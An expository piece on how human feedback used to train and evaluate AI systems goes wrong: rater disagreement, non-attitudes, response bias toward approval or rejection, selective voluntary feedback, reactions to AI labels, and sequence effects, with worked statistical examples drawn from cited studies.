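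A developer might ask doctors to judge answers about the cough. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors judged whether a chatbot's answer met a stated criterion. Most cases had two doctors, and the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of them. They agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, but this partly follows from the method, because an answer's quality was measured by how many doctors passed it. Doctors split about as often where the medicine was uncertain (13.4%) as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%). They split in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information. Telling reviewers how long the user has been coughing might therefore help more than adding another doctor, though ambiguous or incomplete questions explained only about 3% of the variation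 in disagreement.

No expert can judge a politically loaded answer the way a doctor can judge a medical one. A company can write its own standard, and reviewers can then be right or wrong by that standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, for example, describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with reference answers based on the company's published rules for its models. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, so "bias" away from it has none either. Perceptions of bias also differ by party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A developer may still aim for answers that people across the spectrum trust, but then it needs reviewers from both parties, because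 their reactions become the standard. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt could make many models more neutral in a way that more users trusted.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

An approval can be checked against the reviewer's considered judgment only if the reviewer has one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers often don't. It draws on sixty years of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer asked them the same political question months apart. People without an opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answers change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know"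 option, which is one argument for giving reviewers an "unsure" button.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of response. Its examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to chatbots and score the answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model:

| Kind of response | What it means | Example | Recommended treatment | Cases |
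|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The reviewer has no opinion but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The reviewer forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 |
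| Measurement artifact | The reviewer misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen reviewers | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The reviewer has a real view, which may not be fully formed | The answer about insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 | Train on it | 1 |

These 44 cases don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They also sorted the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it was almost automatic that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries counted as non-attitudes. People gave the scores during whole conversations, so some differences may reflect earlier parts of the conversation.

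Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A developer can show a reviewer the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two answers, or check whether the reviewer takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value. For yes-or-no labels, they measure consistency over time by the share of repeated items that get the same label, and they treat a share near 0.5 as a sign of guessing. But guessing produces a share near 0.5 only if the reviewer approves about half of all items. A reviewer who approved 97% of items at random would repeat the same label about 94% of the time ($0.97^2 + 0.03^2$), so a developer has to compare the result with what chance would produce at that reviewer's approval rate.

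None of these tests can detect a difference in interpretation. One reviewer may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will pass.

### Rewording and filtering in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful each of 150 possible chatbot prompts was, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this dataset. They judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three of the pairs, yet 16.7% of the 281 pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but the milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of the 392 pairs of scores.

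A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The reactor prompts averaged scores of 80 and 65, so people as a group seem to have seen some difference between them. For two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for about 11% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% given in the paper's best-known result. Inconsistency here means how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. The researchers repeatedly drew five people and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) flipped when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 (7.3%) flipped when they drew only from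 the less consistent half. Only the sum of these percentages, 18.7%, comes close to the published figure, and it includes flips that occurred when the *consistent* people were left out.

The direction of the effect is more important than its size. The more consistent half gave scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, so filtering makes the labels stricter. This doesn't show that the stricter labels are more accurate. Someone who gives a high score to everything about child harm will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes mild prompts from serious ones within that theme. Labels in this dataset are also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

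### Weak preferences and repeated questions

Variable answers can also come from a real but weak preference. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts would give a different answer on 37.5% of repeats, but a model that learns that 75% rate has learned something true about that person.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, where a person weighs legitimate considerations differently on different days. But they reply that the same variability can come from someone with no preference, or from the wording and order of the items, which a model should not learn. They add that a more elaborate statistical model of noise wouldn't solve the problem, because a non-attitude should be thrown out while a weak preference should be kept. Their argument is convincing for wording and order, but it is hard to apply to an individual reviewer, since a weak preference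 and a non-attitude can look identical in the data.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%). Stronger preferences were repeated more often, as expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences when they built their reward model, which then predicted people's choices 72.8% of the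 time, about as often as people repeated their own clear choices.

Ignoring ties, we would see 68% agreement if everyone had a weak preference on every pair and chose their favourite 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. We would also see it if people had completely fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, since $0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$. A third judgment of each pair wouldn't help distinguish these cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. With four judgments, the answers would split two–two on 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second. A developer would need several hundred pairs to detect that difference reliably.

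Other tasks give different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and no rating changed by more than one point when repeated. Similarity is closer to an observable property than preference is. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated AI-generated images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

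*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring annotators with repeated items, on the assumption that a committed annotator will be consistent. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but on matters of preference the check could penalise careful reviewers whose preferences are weak. In the memory study, people changed their minds about a third of the time, even when judging answers to their own questions.

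### Error, different criteria and different values

When two reviewers disagree about an output, one of them may have made a mistake, they may understand the instructions differently, or they may want different things from an AI. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot responses in 350 conversations. Some people called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Others thought it was inadequate for the chatbot to change the subject after a harmful remark, a case the instructions didn't address. College-educated people tended to think it was unsafe for the chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, while people with less education tended to think it was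 safe.

Mistakes call for better training and checks, and unclear instructions need rewriting. If people have different values, the developer has to decide whose values count. A majority vote hides which of these problems caused a disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues worked only from the labels, and they acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why. For example, the gap between the education groups could reflect different values or different beliefs about the risks of a cough.

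To find out why reviewers disagree, a developer needs each of them to label some outputs more than once, which can reveal momentary slips. Suppose two reviewers each give the same label on 90% of repeats. If they differed only through random slips, they would also agree with each other on 90% of outputs. If they agree on only 75%, they must have stable, opposite views on about 19% of outputs. This calculation isn't possible with the HealthBench data, because no doctor judged the same case twice. Earlier work on breast biopsies, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, suggests that momentary variation could be large. When pathologists looked again at borderline cases, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

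A stable difference between reviewers can still come from a mistake, since a reviewer may misread an instruction the same way every time. If a fact or a clear policy settles the answer, test items can expose such mistakes. Otherwise the developer can ask reviewers for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations anonymously and upheld 88.6% of their own. Removing the labels that annotators no longer defended raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So some of the disagreement was error, but much of it remained after people had reconsidered. Such explanations are imperfect evidence, since the annotators had also seen one another's reasons,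 and people in choice-blindness experiments often defend choices they never made.

The developer can then clarify the instruction and collect new labels. If the reviewers of the cough answer now agree, they had probably been using different criteria. If they agree that the policy allows the answer but still think a chatbot shouldn't give it, they disagree with the policy. Their rejections are then errors by the policy's standard but correct by their own considered judgment.

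## Leaning toward approval or rejection

Response bias is a tendency to favor approval or rejection for reasons other than evidence of a fault. For example, if the thumbs-down button opens a long form, users have a reason to approve even a faulty answer.

The criterion $c$ measures how far a rater leans toward approval or rejection. The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of error does, so a lenient or strict one isn't necessarily a mistake. It makes the labels worse when it differs from the one the developer wants.

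### Even and uneven leanings

Some influences shift reviewers' criterion for approval by the same amount for every output. This raises or lowers all approval rates but doesn't change how the outputs rank. Other influences depend on an output's content or style, and these are harder to notice.

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 is as lenient as Reviewer A ($c = +0.70$) on answers they agree with, and as strict as Reviewer B ($c = -0.70$) on answers they disagree with. If they agree with half of the faulty outputs and half of the sound ones, they reject 77.5% of the faulty outputs and 22.5% of the sound ones. The standard formulas then give a $c$ of 0 and a d′ of 1.5. The developer would conclude that the reviewer is unbiased but rather poor at finding faults, and might pay for training that the reviewer doesn't need. Calculating $c$ separately for the two kinds of answer would show that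 the reviewer is lenient on one and strict on the other.

An uneven leaning can make a reviewer approve faulty answers they agree with more often than sound answers they disagree with. This happens when the gap between the two criteria is larger than d′. With the same criteria and a d′ of 1.0, the reviewer would approve 58% of those faulty answers and 42% of those sound ones.

| Source of the leaning | Example | Effect |
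|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Rejecting takes more work than approving | Even, if every rejection takes the same work |
| Agreement as the default | The suggestion is already on the screen | Mostly even |
| Encouragement | A trainer praises a struggling robot | Roughly even for one learner, but may differ between learners |
| Agreeable content | The answer matches the reviewer's opinion | Depends on the content |
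| Choosing whether to answer | Users rate only some of the outputs | Changes which judgments the developer receives, even if no criterion moves |

### Extra work and easy defaults

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting takes more work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Half the workers only had to mark each figure correct or incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

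The workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer of both the wrong figures and the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. These results fit an even shift toward leniency. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or seemed too hard to win.

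Approval can also be the easiest option because the output is already in place. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an AI whose suggestions appeared automatically in their text editor. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," one participant said. Participants readily kept suggestions they only loosely agreed with, and often rejected those that conflicted with their opinions. The default seems to have made them less strict in general, though which suggestions they kept seems to have depended on agreement. These findings come from interviews, which show how people explained their choices but don't measure the size of either effect.

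### Encouraging a learner

People who train an agent by reward and punishment usually reward it more than they punish it. In a 2006 experiment, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake (*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*). The robot chose its own actions, and participants could only send it positive or negative messages by dragging a bar up or down. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do alone by the end. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive.

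Most participants gave mainly positive messages even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so its improvement can't be the only reason for the praise. Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Participants may also have stopped sending negative messages because the robot showed no immediate reaction to them.

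Fifteen participants rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was still empty on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot to use it next rather than to judge past behaviour. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that negative feedback also carries information about what the robot should do next. A learner that treats positive and negative feedback simply as +1 and −1 loses this information.

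Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same leaning in data from 46 people, of whom 27 had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines a game, although even a very weak player makes some reasonable moves. This is good evidence of a leaning toward approval, but $c$ can't be calculated because nobody classified the individual moves as good or bad.

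Trainers' leaning can vary with how much weight a robot gives to future rewards. In another of Knox and Stone's experiments, 42 people trained a simulated robot to find water in a small maze. A discount factor $\gamma$, which differed between robots, set this weight. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, so when $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. All of the trainers whose robots had a $\gamma$ of 0 gave mainly rewards, but most of those whose robots had a $\gamma$ of 0.99 or 1 gave mainly punishments.

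Praise can keep a far-sighted robot from finishing its task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop that earns an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 50 in total, which may be more than the robot expects from reaching the water and ending the task. Trainers may have punished these robots more because they did worse. The result also fits the idea that people use whichever answer seems to work. One trainer, whose robot had a $\gamma$ of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Trainers also tend to reward improvement relative to the learner's current behaviour, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

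A more recent robot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), fixed the share of failures in advance. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot whose task was to pick up a soft toy and move it to a target. The robot had a cute face with large eyes in one set of four clips and a plainer face in the other. Each set had two successes and two clear failures, and participants could press a positive or negative key at any time.

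Participants gave an average of 1.71 positive responses for each negative one to the robot with the plain face, and 2.65 to the one with the cute face. The recordings showed equal numbers of successes and failures, so good performance alone probably doesn't explain the surplus, though a failed attempt can include some good movements. The difference between the faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.061, one-tailed), so the study doesn't establish that cuteness increases the leaning toward approval. Some participants encouraged the robot or said it was "trying his best", even though feedback couldn't change a recording.

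### What silence means

A trainer can also give no feedback, and trainers differ in what they mean by it. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to train a simulated dog to chase away rats. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

The researchers classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored incorrect ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In only 6, the trainer usually punished incorrect moves and ignored correct ones, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded to anything.

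The volunteers included experienced dog trainers, who often teach with rewards alone. When paid online workers trained the same dog, they responded to both good and bad moves in 85% of sessions and focused on rewards in 14%. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference, which is another reason to be cautious about claiming that a cute face affects feedback.

Loftin and colleagues' model shows how to interpret silence. Let $s_+$ be the chance that a trainer stays silent after a move that they think is correct, $s_-$ the chance that they stay silent after a move that they think is incorrect, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that they misjudge a move. Then

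$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)s_+ + \varepsilon s_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon s_+ + (1-\varepsilon)s_-$$

Suppose half of the dog's moves are correct and two trainers each misjudge 5% of moves. One trainer, Rita, likes to give rewards, so she stays silent after 10% of the moves she thinks are correct and 90% of those she thinks are incorrect. By the formulas, she is silent after 14% of the moves that really are correct and 86% of those that are incorrect. If she says nothing, there is only a 14% chance that the move was correct.

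Paul prefers to punish mistakes, so his two rates are reversed. If he says nothing after the same move, there is an 86% chance that it was correct. If a third trainer is silent equally often after correct and incorrect moves, the silence gives no information and the chance remains 50%.

A learner can infer which kind of trainer it has from the moves it has already learned are correct or incorrect through explicit rewards and punishments. It checks whether the trainer tends to stay silent after the correct moves or the incorrect ones. In the second volunteer study, a learner that did this learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than one that ignored silence. Trainers seldom change their habits, which helps the method. In the first study, about 85% of sessions followed the same strategy in both halves.

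Chatbot users are harder to interpret because they give no feedback on almost all messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because a heart is unambiguously positive, but a missing heart carries almost no information when only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Even if half of all messages deserved a heart, and users never gave one to a message that didn't, a missing heart would only lower the chance that a message deserved one from 50% to 49.95%. In the more cautious approach of *Learning through Discernment* (2026), an assistant learns from users' reactions, and the instructions for interpreting them count silence, or moving on without a word, as no clear verdict.

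### Who chooses to answer

When feedback is voluntary, the judgments that a developer receives can be badly skewed even if each of them is right. Let $p$ be the share of answers that satisfy users, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user respond. The share of positive ratings is

$$\frac{p\,r_+}{p\,r_+ + (1-p)\,r_-}$$

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates user ratings on a dataset in which 62.5% of answers are good. In the simulations, dissatisfied users are up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. At that extreme, only 14% of ratings would be positive, and collecting more ratings would give the same 14% with greater precision. The paper cites evidence that users of deployed systems rate 0.5% to 5% of interactions, and that response rates vary 10- to 30-fold between topics.

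Whether users rate a message also depends on the kind of message. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a commercial chatbot, reports that users often don't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer instead. They also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is often thanking them or wishing them good night. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A high thumbs-up rate may therefore reflect the topic or the stage of the conversation more than the quality of the answer.

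Users' written replies are more negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled the feedback in two collections of chatbot conversations and found that negative feedback was frequent in later messages, while positive feedback was rare. Users who need a better answer have a reason to complain, but satisfied users can leave without replying. Developers could therefore get opposite impressions of the same chatbot depending on whether they train on hearts or written replies.

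### Leaning for or against an AI

Knowing that an AI produced something can also make people more or less likely to approve it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos studied this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.

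The proposed mark was always wrong by three points. It was too low in one version of the exercise, where four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, and too high in the other, where only one answer was right and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When a proposed mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if it came from the AI than if it came from a colleague. Their marks were an average of 1.59 points from the fair mark for the AI's proposals and 1.39 points for a colleague's, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. The paper's main result is that the AI label made the gap 22% larger, based on an estimated difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for differences between teachers.

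When the proposal was too high, the gaps were about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for the AI, which is not a significant difference. That estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for low marks. However, a combined analysis found that the AI label's effect differed significantly between the two versions. A general leaning toward the AI would have affected its high marks as well as its low ones, so the leaning seems to depend on what the AI recommends.

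Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI as competent. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. The main result is more convincing, because the list made the fair mark easy to work out, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the result. But the teachers could adjust the mark instead of just approving or rejecting it. And because no proposed mark was correct, the experiment can't show how often the label would lead teachers to change a fair one.

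Other studies have found that people lean against AI. Fabio and colleagues' participants accepted more answers labelled "ChatGPT", but Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found the reverse for news. In two experiments, 4,976 people in the US and UK rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label therefore made people stricter without helping them tell true headlines from false ones.

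Reviewers' decisions also vary with their attitudes toward AI. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers about AI a week before the task. Those with more negative views rejected more figures, including more correct ones, while those with favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong, which gave strict reviewers an advantage. If only 5% had been wrong, the sceptics' extra false rejections could easily have outweighed the extra errors they caught.

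People can also lose the benefit of good advice by distrusting it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and that seeing those predictions did not improve their performance on average.

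## How earlier items change the next judgment

Earlier items can make a reviewer more lenient or more strict on the next one. An answer with a small mistake may look acceptable right after a disastrous one, and a reviewer who has approved six commands in a row may feel that a rejection is due. Psychologists call these changes sequence effects. An overall approval rate doesn't show them, because a reviewer can be too lenient on some items and too strict on others without changing the rate.

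### Three effects called anchoring

Researchers use the word "anchoring" for at least three effects.

One effect is that a reviewer who has just clicked "approve" or "reject" becomes more likely to click the same button again, whatever the next output is like. Psychologists call this choice-history bias. Serial dependence is a broader term for any influence of recent items or answers on the current judgment.

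Reviewers also compare each output with the one before it, so a mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one and worse after an excellent one.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "anchoring" to mean the pull of a number on an estimate. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) describes the psychologists' 1974 experiment, in which two groups had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The group shown 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and the group shown the numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result too little. A reviewer who sees an automatic quality score beside an answer could make the same mistake. The Greek teachers in the study by Goulas and colleagues, who saw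 a proposed mark before choosing their own, could have made it too, although they may also have trusted the grader.

After a reviewer rejects a faulty output, attraction makes another rejection more likely and contrast makes it less likely. The two can cancel out, so both may affect a reviewer whose judgments show no overall sequence effect.

### Separating the last answer from the last item

Reviewers reject faulty outputs more often than sound ones, so a reviewer's previous judgment usually matches the quality of the previous item. This makes it hard to tell which of the two influences the next judgment. Psychologists have separated their effects using very simple stimuli.

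Feigin, Baror and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices*, showed people circles for a quarter of a second each and asked whether each was left or right of the screen's centre. In most versions of the experiment, people first saw one to nine circles, about 84% of them on one side, and then a test circle that was equally likely to be on either side. After a series mostly on the right, people were more likely to say the test circle was on the right.

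This pull remained when participants used different keys for the earlier circles, so it didn't come from repeating a finger movement. It was weaker but still present when they judged the earlier circles without pressing any key. But when they judged the *colour* of the earlier circles, the positions of those circles had no detectable effect. The pull therefore depended on people having judged the earlier circles' positions, not just having seen them. If the same is true of text, rejecting one answer for rudeness may have little effect on whether a reviewer thinks the next one is accurate.

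In *Laws of concatenated perception*, Pascucci, Mancuso and colleagues (2019) asked people to reproduce the tilt of striped patches by turning a bar. A person's previous response predicted their current error better than the previous patch did. When participants had to withhold a response, their next report shifted slightly away from the patch they had just seen. Pascucci and colleagues suggest that the visual system adapts to what it has just seen, which exaggerates differences, while the decision process stays tuned to the last decision, which reduces them.

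Gallagher and Benton (2024) tested this more directly in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*. Whenever a participant misreported a tilt by 10 to 30 degrees, they set the next pattern's tilt exactly halfway between the true and reported tilts, so attraction to the previous pattern and attraction to the previous answer would produce errors in opposite directions. Participants' reports shifted toward their previous answer and away from the previous pattern.

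These experiments are good evidence that attraction comes mainly from the person's previous answer. They are weaker evidence about contrast in text, because adaptation to a tilted pattern is a property of vision. A reviewer who finds an AI's answer poor because the last one was excellent is probably comparing the two, which is a different process with a similar result.

### A model with the previous answer in it

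Feigin and colleagues separated the two influences with a logistic model, which works equally well for approvals and rejections. Let $x_t$ be the evidence of a fault in item $t$, and let $r_{t-1}$ be $+1$ if the reviewer rejected the previous item and $-1$ if the reviewer approved it. Then

$$P(\text{reject item } t) = \sigma\big(b_0 + b_1 x_t + h\,r_{t-1} + k\,x_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The constant $b_0$ reflects the reviewer's general leaning, and $b_1$ shows how strongly the reviewer responds to evidence. A positive $h$ means attraction to the previous answer and a negative $h$ means reversal. A negative $k$ means contrast, since strong evidence of a fault in the last item then makes a rejection of this one less likely. In the circle experiment, the coefficient for previous answers was clearly positive wherever participants had judged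 position throughout, while the coefficient for previous positions was small.

If $k = 0$ and $h = +0.15$, a reviewer who would otherwise reject a borderline output half the time rejects it with probability $\sigma(0.15)$, or about 54%, after a rejection and $\sigma(-0.15)$, or about 46%, after an approval. With $h = -0.15$, the two figures are swapped. The effect is much smaller on clear cases. If the reviewer would otherwise reject an output 95% of the time, $h = +0.15$ changes that to 95.7% after a rejection and 94.2% after an approval.

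In signal detection terms, the previous answer shifts the reviewer's criterion, $c$, by about 0.09 in either direction, while Reviewers A and B each differ from a neutral reviewer by 0.70. If the items are in random order and the reviewer rejects about half of them, these shifts lower a d′ of 1.90 by less than 0.01 and barely change the average $c$. A developer who calculates only d′ and $c$ won't detect them.

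The model can also mislead a developer who pools several reviewers. For example, suppose two reviewers have no sequence effect, but one approves 90% of outputs and the other 50%. If they review equally many, 76% of the outputs that follow an approval are approved, compared with 57% of those that follow a rejection. The lenient reviewer supplies most of the approvals, and that alone produces a gap that looks like strong attraction.

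Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, discuss this problem and an opposite one. Subtracting each person's average removes the false attraction but creates a false reversal in short sequences, because a decision above someone's average has to be balanced by others below it. In a batch of ten items, this produces a correlation of about −0.11 between neighbouring answers even if the answers are independent. Chen and colleagues instead controlled for the average of each person's other decisions.

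### How far back the effect reaches

In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making* (2023), Benwell, Beyer and colleagues asked people whether a striped patch tilted left or right, and how confident they were. The patches came in random order, and the analysis included 37 people with 416 judgments each. As a group, they were biased toward the answer they had given one, two or three trials earlier. The previous answer shifted their bias toward one response (the criterion) but did not change how well they could tell left from right (d′).

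The group result hides large differences between people. When each person was analyzed separately, only 13 of the 37 showed a statistically significant effect. Ten of these tended to repeat their previous answer, and three tended to alternate.

Confidence ratings depended much more on earlier trials. Thirty-four participants had a significant tendency to repeat their previous rating, and the effect was detectable up to 25 trials later. On average, the previous rating influenced confidence about as much as the patch itself did. This is a drawback of using confidence ratings to trace an ROC curve, because a rating of "very sure" may partly reflect the rating before it.

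An item from two trials back may seem to influence the current judgment directly when it does not. Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026), in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, point out that if each response depends on the one before it, an early item can affect a much later response through the responses in between. An analysis of only the early item and the late response will then find a link between them, even though the person no longer uses the early item.

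In simulated experiments where only the previous response mattered, the usual analysis still found a significant effect from two trials back 65% of the time with some settings. Removing the effect of the previous response first, and then testing whether the older item explains any of what is left, reduced these false findings to between 6% and 8%.

They then applied the correction to data from a well-known 2014 experiment on tilted patterns, which had four participants. The estimated effect from two trials back fell from 0.90 degrees to 0.42 and was no longer significant. But the new 95% interval runs from −1.11 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one larger than the original estimate.

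The warning concerns tasks in which people reproduce a stimulus, but the logic also applies to yes-or-no answers. In the invented case with $h = +0.15$, a rejection raises the chance of rejecting the next borderline output by 7.5 percentage points. Through its effect on that next answer alone, it raises the chance of rejecting the following output by $0.075^2$, or about 0.6 points. A chain of small effects therefore fades quickly. Benwell and colleagues didn't control for the previous answer when they tested older ones, but the effect they found was statistically at least as clear two and three trials back as one trial back, which a fading chain doesn't easily explain. A leaning toward approval or rejection that shifts slowly during the session could produce that pattern.

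### Evidence from labelling

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether an online worker's previous label predicted the current one after controlling for the correct label. In most cases, the correct label came from experts.

Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. The researchers excluded workers who had given every item the same label, since such workers can't show a sequence effect. The remaining workers tended to reverse their last answer, with coefficients of −0.19 for the sentences and −0.51 for the events. These coefficients compare a previous answer of 1 with one of 0, so they correspond to an $h$ of about −0.10 and −0.26. A worker who would otherwise be evenly divided would answer "true" about 48%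 of the time after a "true" and 52% after a "false" in the sentence task, and 44% and 56% in the event task.

The same paper found attraction when workers used a sliding scale from 0 to 100 to rate how well machine translations of Spanish news preserved the meaning. This is the closest of these tasks to reviewing AI output, although the translation systems date from 2013. Among reliable workers, an increase of one standard deviation in the previous score was associated with an increase of 0.03 standard deviations in the current score. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the figure was 0.19. The reliable workers' coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had become used to the scale.

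The coefficient of 0.03 probably understates the effect. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from at least 15 workers as the correct answer. These workers had all seen the translations in the same order, so any bias they shared was also in that average. In a simpler comparison, translations that followed a good one scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than translations that followed a bad one, even after averaging 15 workers' scores. That figure could be too high, since some better translations may have followed good ones by chance.

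A fourth dataset, in which workers rated several emotions for each news headline, showed no significant effect among reliable workers. Six other ratings came between one judgment of anger and the next, which may have weakened any influence of the first on the second.

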